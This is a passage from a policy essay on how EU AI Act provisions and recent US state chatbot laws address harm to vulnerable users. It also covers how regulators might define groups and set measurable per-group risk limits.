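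Other duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess students. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside this class. *Article 9* requires companies to test high-risk systems against thresholds chosen in advance. They must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. But they only have to judge whether the risk from each hazard and the overall risk are acceptable. A company could record that a vulnerable group's risk had doubled and still decide that the overall risk was acceptable.

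The July amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Whether a system that receives many small updates is covered will depend on what counts as a significant change.

The EU AI Act's rules on testing are much closer to medical ethics. *Article 60* covers trials of high-risk systems on real people before the systems go on sale, and the amendments extended it to AI in many regulated products. A company must submit a plan to a national authority, and in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. A trial can last six months and be extended once for six more. The company must appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of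 age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Reversal can work for a hiring decision, but it cannot undo three weeks of conversation that fed a delusion.

Article 60 also requires the company to fix the danger immediately or suspend the trial after a serious incident, and makes it liable for any damage the trial causes. But this stopping rule works only if someone recognises the incident, so a gradual rise in suicidal thinking among a few hundred participants might never trigger it.

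Participants must agree beforehand and may withdraw without giving a reason. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* lists what they must be told, including the purpose of the trial and any "possible inconvenience". That phrase understates a risk of injury, but the Act's definition of informed consent is broader and requires the company to explain everything relevant to a person's decision.

These rules on trials have applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before most duties on launched systems begin. On paper, a company therefore faces stricter conditions for a declared test than for an untested launch. Michelle Meyer warned about this incentive to launch without testing in her defence of A/B tests. It will weaken once the later duties begin, but it will remain for ordinary chatbots, which neither set of rules usually covers.

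The amendments create a possible independent monitor by making the EU's AI Office responsible for overseeing most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The office can order a company to preserve data and explain its systems, and can appoint outside experts to help. It can also fine companies that break the Act and impose daily penalties on those that obstruct an investigation. But the Act does not require companies to keep any group's risk from an ordinary chatbot below a limit, so the office has no such limit to enforce.

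### What American states require

American states regulate chatbots more directly, mainly by requiring or banning particular features. California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human and have a plan for mental health crises. They must also block sexual content for minors and remind them to take breaks. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, notes that the law lets people sue.

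As passed in 2025, SB 243 also requires companies to report to the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the product has more users, or that its software has become better at detecting users in danger. The figure would be more useful if companies also reported the number of users in each age group and what happened after the referrals.

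Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027. They go further than California's by regulating design choices meant to keep people engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). This approach is promising because it addresses a cause of harm without requiring anyone to count injuries first.

California added more protections for children in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that they include limits on chatbot sessions. Of these measures, a session limit is the most like a radiation limit, since it restricts each child's exposure instead of the average. But time is a crude measure of dose, because an hour of help with algebra is less dangerous than an hour of romantic role-play. The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children,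 according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

New York followed in October. Its law requires companies to block "harmful features" for users under 18, such as a chatbot pretending to be a friend, as Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. It is much easier for a company to check for a feature than to measure a group's risk. But a list of features can leave out new dangers, and a child may talk to a chatbot as a friend even if it never claims to be one.

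Most of these protections depend on age, which companies can estimate fairly well. They do much less for an adult in a first manic episode. Crisis plans are an exception, but they may not help if he feels wonderful and never mentions suicide.

### Who draws the groups

How well a limit on each group's risk protects people depends on which groups are listed. The AI Act defines 68 terms but not vulnerability, and its wording varies (Oxford University Press, 2024). Article 60 refers to age and disability, Article 5 adds social and economic circumstances, and Article 9 mentions "other vulnerable groups" without naming them. The groups a company chooses may not include someone who has just lost a job and stopped sleeping.

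A company could also define some groups by exposure, much as the ICRP does with its representative person. For example, it could report separately on adults who talk to its chatbot for more than three hours a day, or who mostly use it late at night for emotional support. It would not need to know anyone's diagnosis, and people would move in and out of the group as their circumstances changed. It should sort people by how they used the product before an update, because the update may change how long they talk.

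A company could make a group's risk look smaller by defining the group more broadly. If it added 150,000 ordinary users to G, G's measured risk under the invented update would fall from 200 to about 100 per 100,000, although nobody would be any safer. Critics can also make a harmless update look harmful by checking many groups. If they compare 20 groups, using the usual 5% standard for each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems worse off. A regulator or independent monitor should therefore choose a short list of groups before the release and treat apparent harm in any other group as a lead to investigate.

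Some groups are too small for anyone to check whether a strict limit has been met. Suppose the limit allowed an update to add no more than 10 cases per 100,000 to G's existing rate of 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase that large, researchers would need about 1.6 million members of G on each version for a year, but G has only 150,000. Counting warning signs instead of cases would reduce the number to about 81,000 on each version, or 162,000 in total, which is still slightly more than the whole group. Several companies could pool their results, but for many small groups a limit on dangerous replies in simulated conversations is the only one that anyone could enforce before a launch.

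Limits can also harm people, including the about 200 people outside G whom the invented update would protect. A regulator should therefore be willing to grant exceptions when the benefit to others, such as preventing deaths, is large and as serious as the harm to G, and the company has tried to protect G in other ways. Convenience or higher ratings would not justify an exception.

A company could also meet any limit by banning everyone in the group. Its reports would then show zero risk to the group from the product, whatever happened to the people it had turned away. A regulator could discourage this by requiring the company to try a safer version first and to follow up with a sample of the people it excluded. Following up would be expensive and some people would refuse to take part, but otherwise the company could report zero risk for a group without making anyone in it safer.
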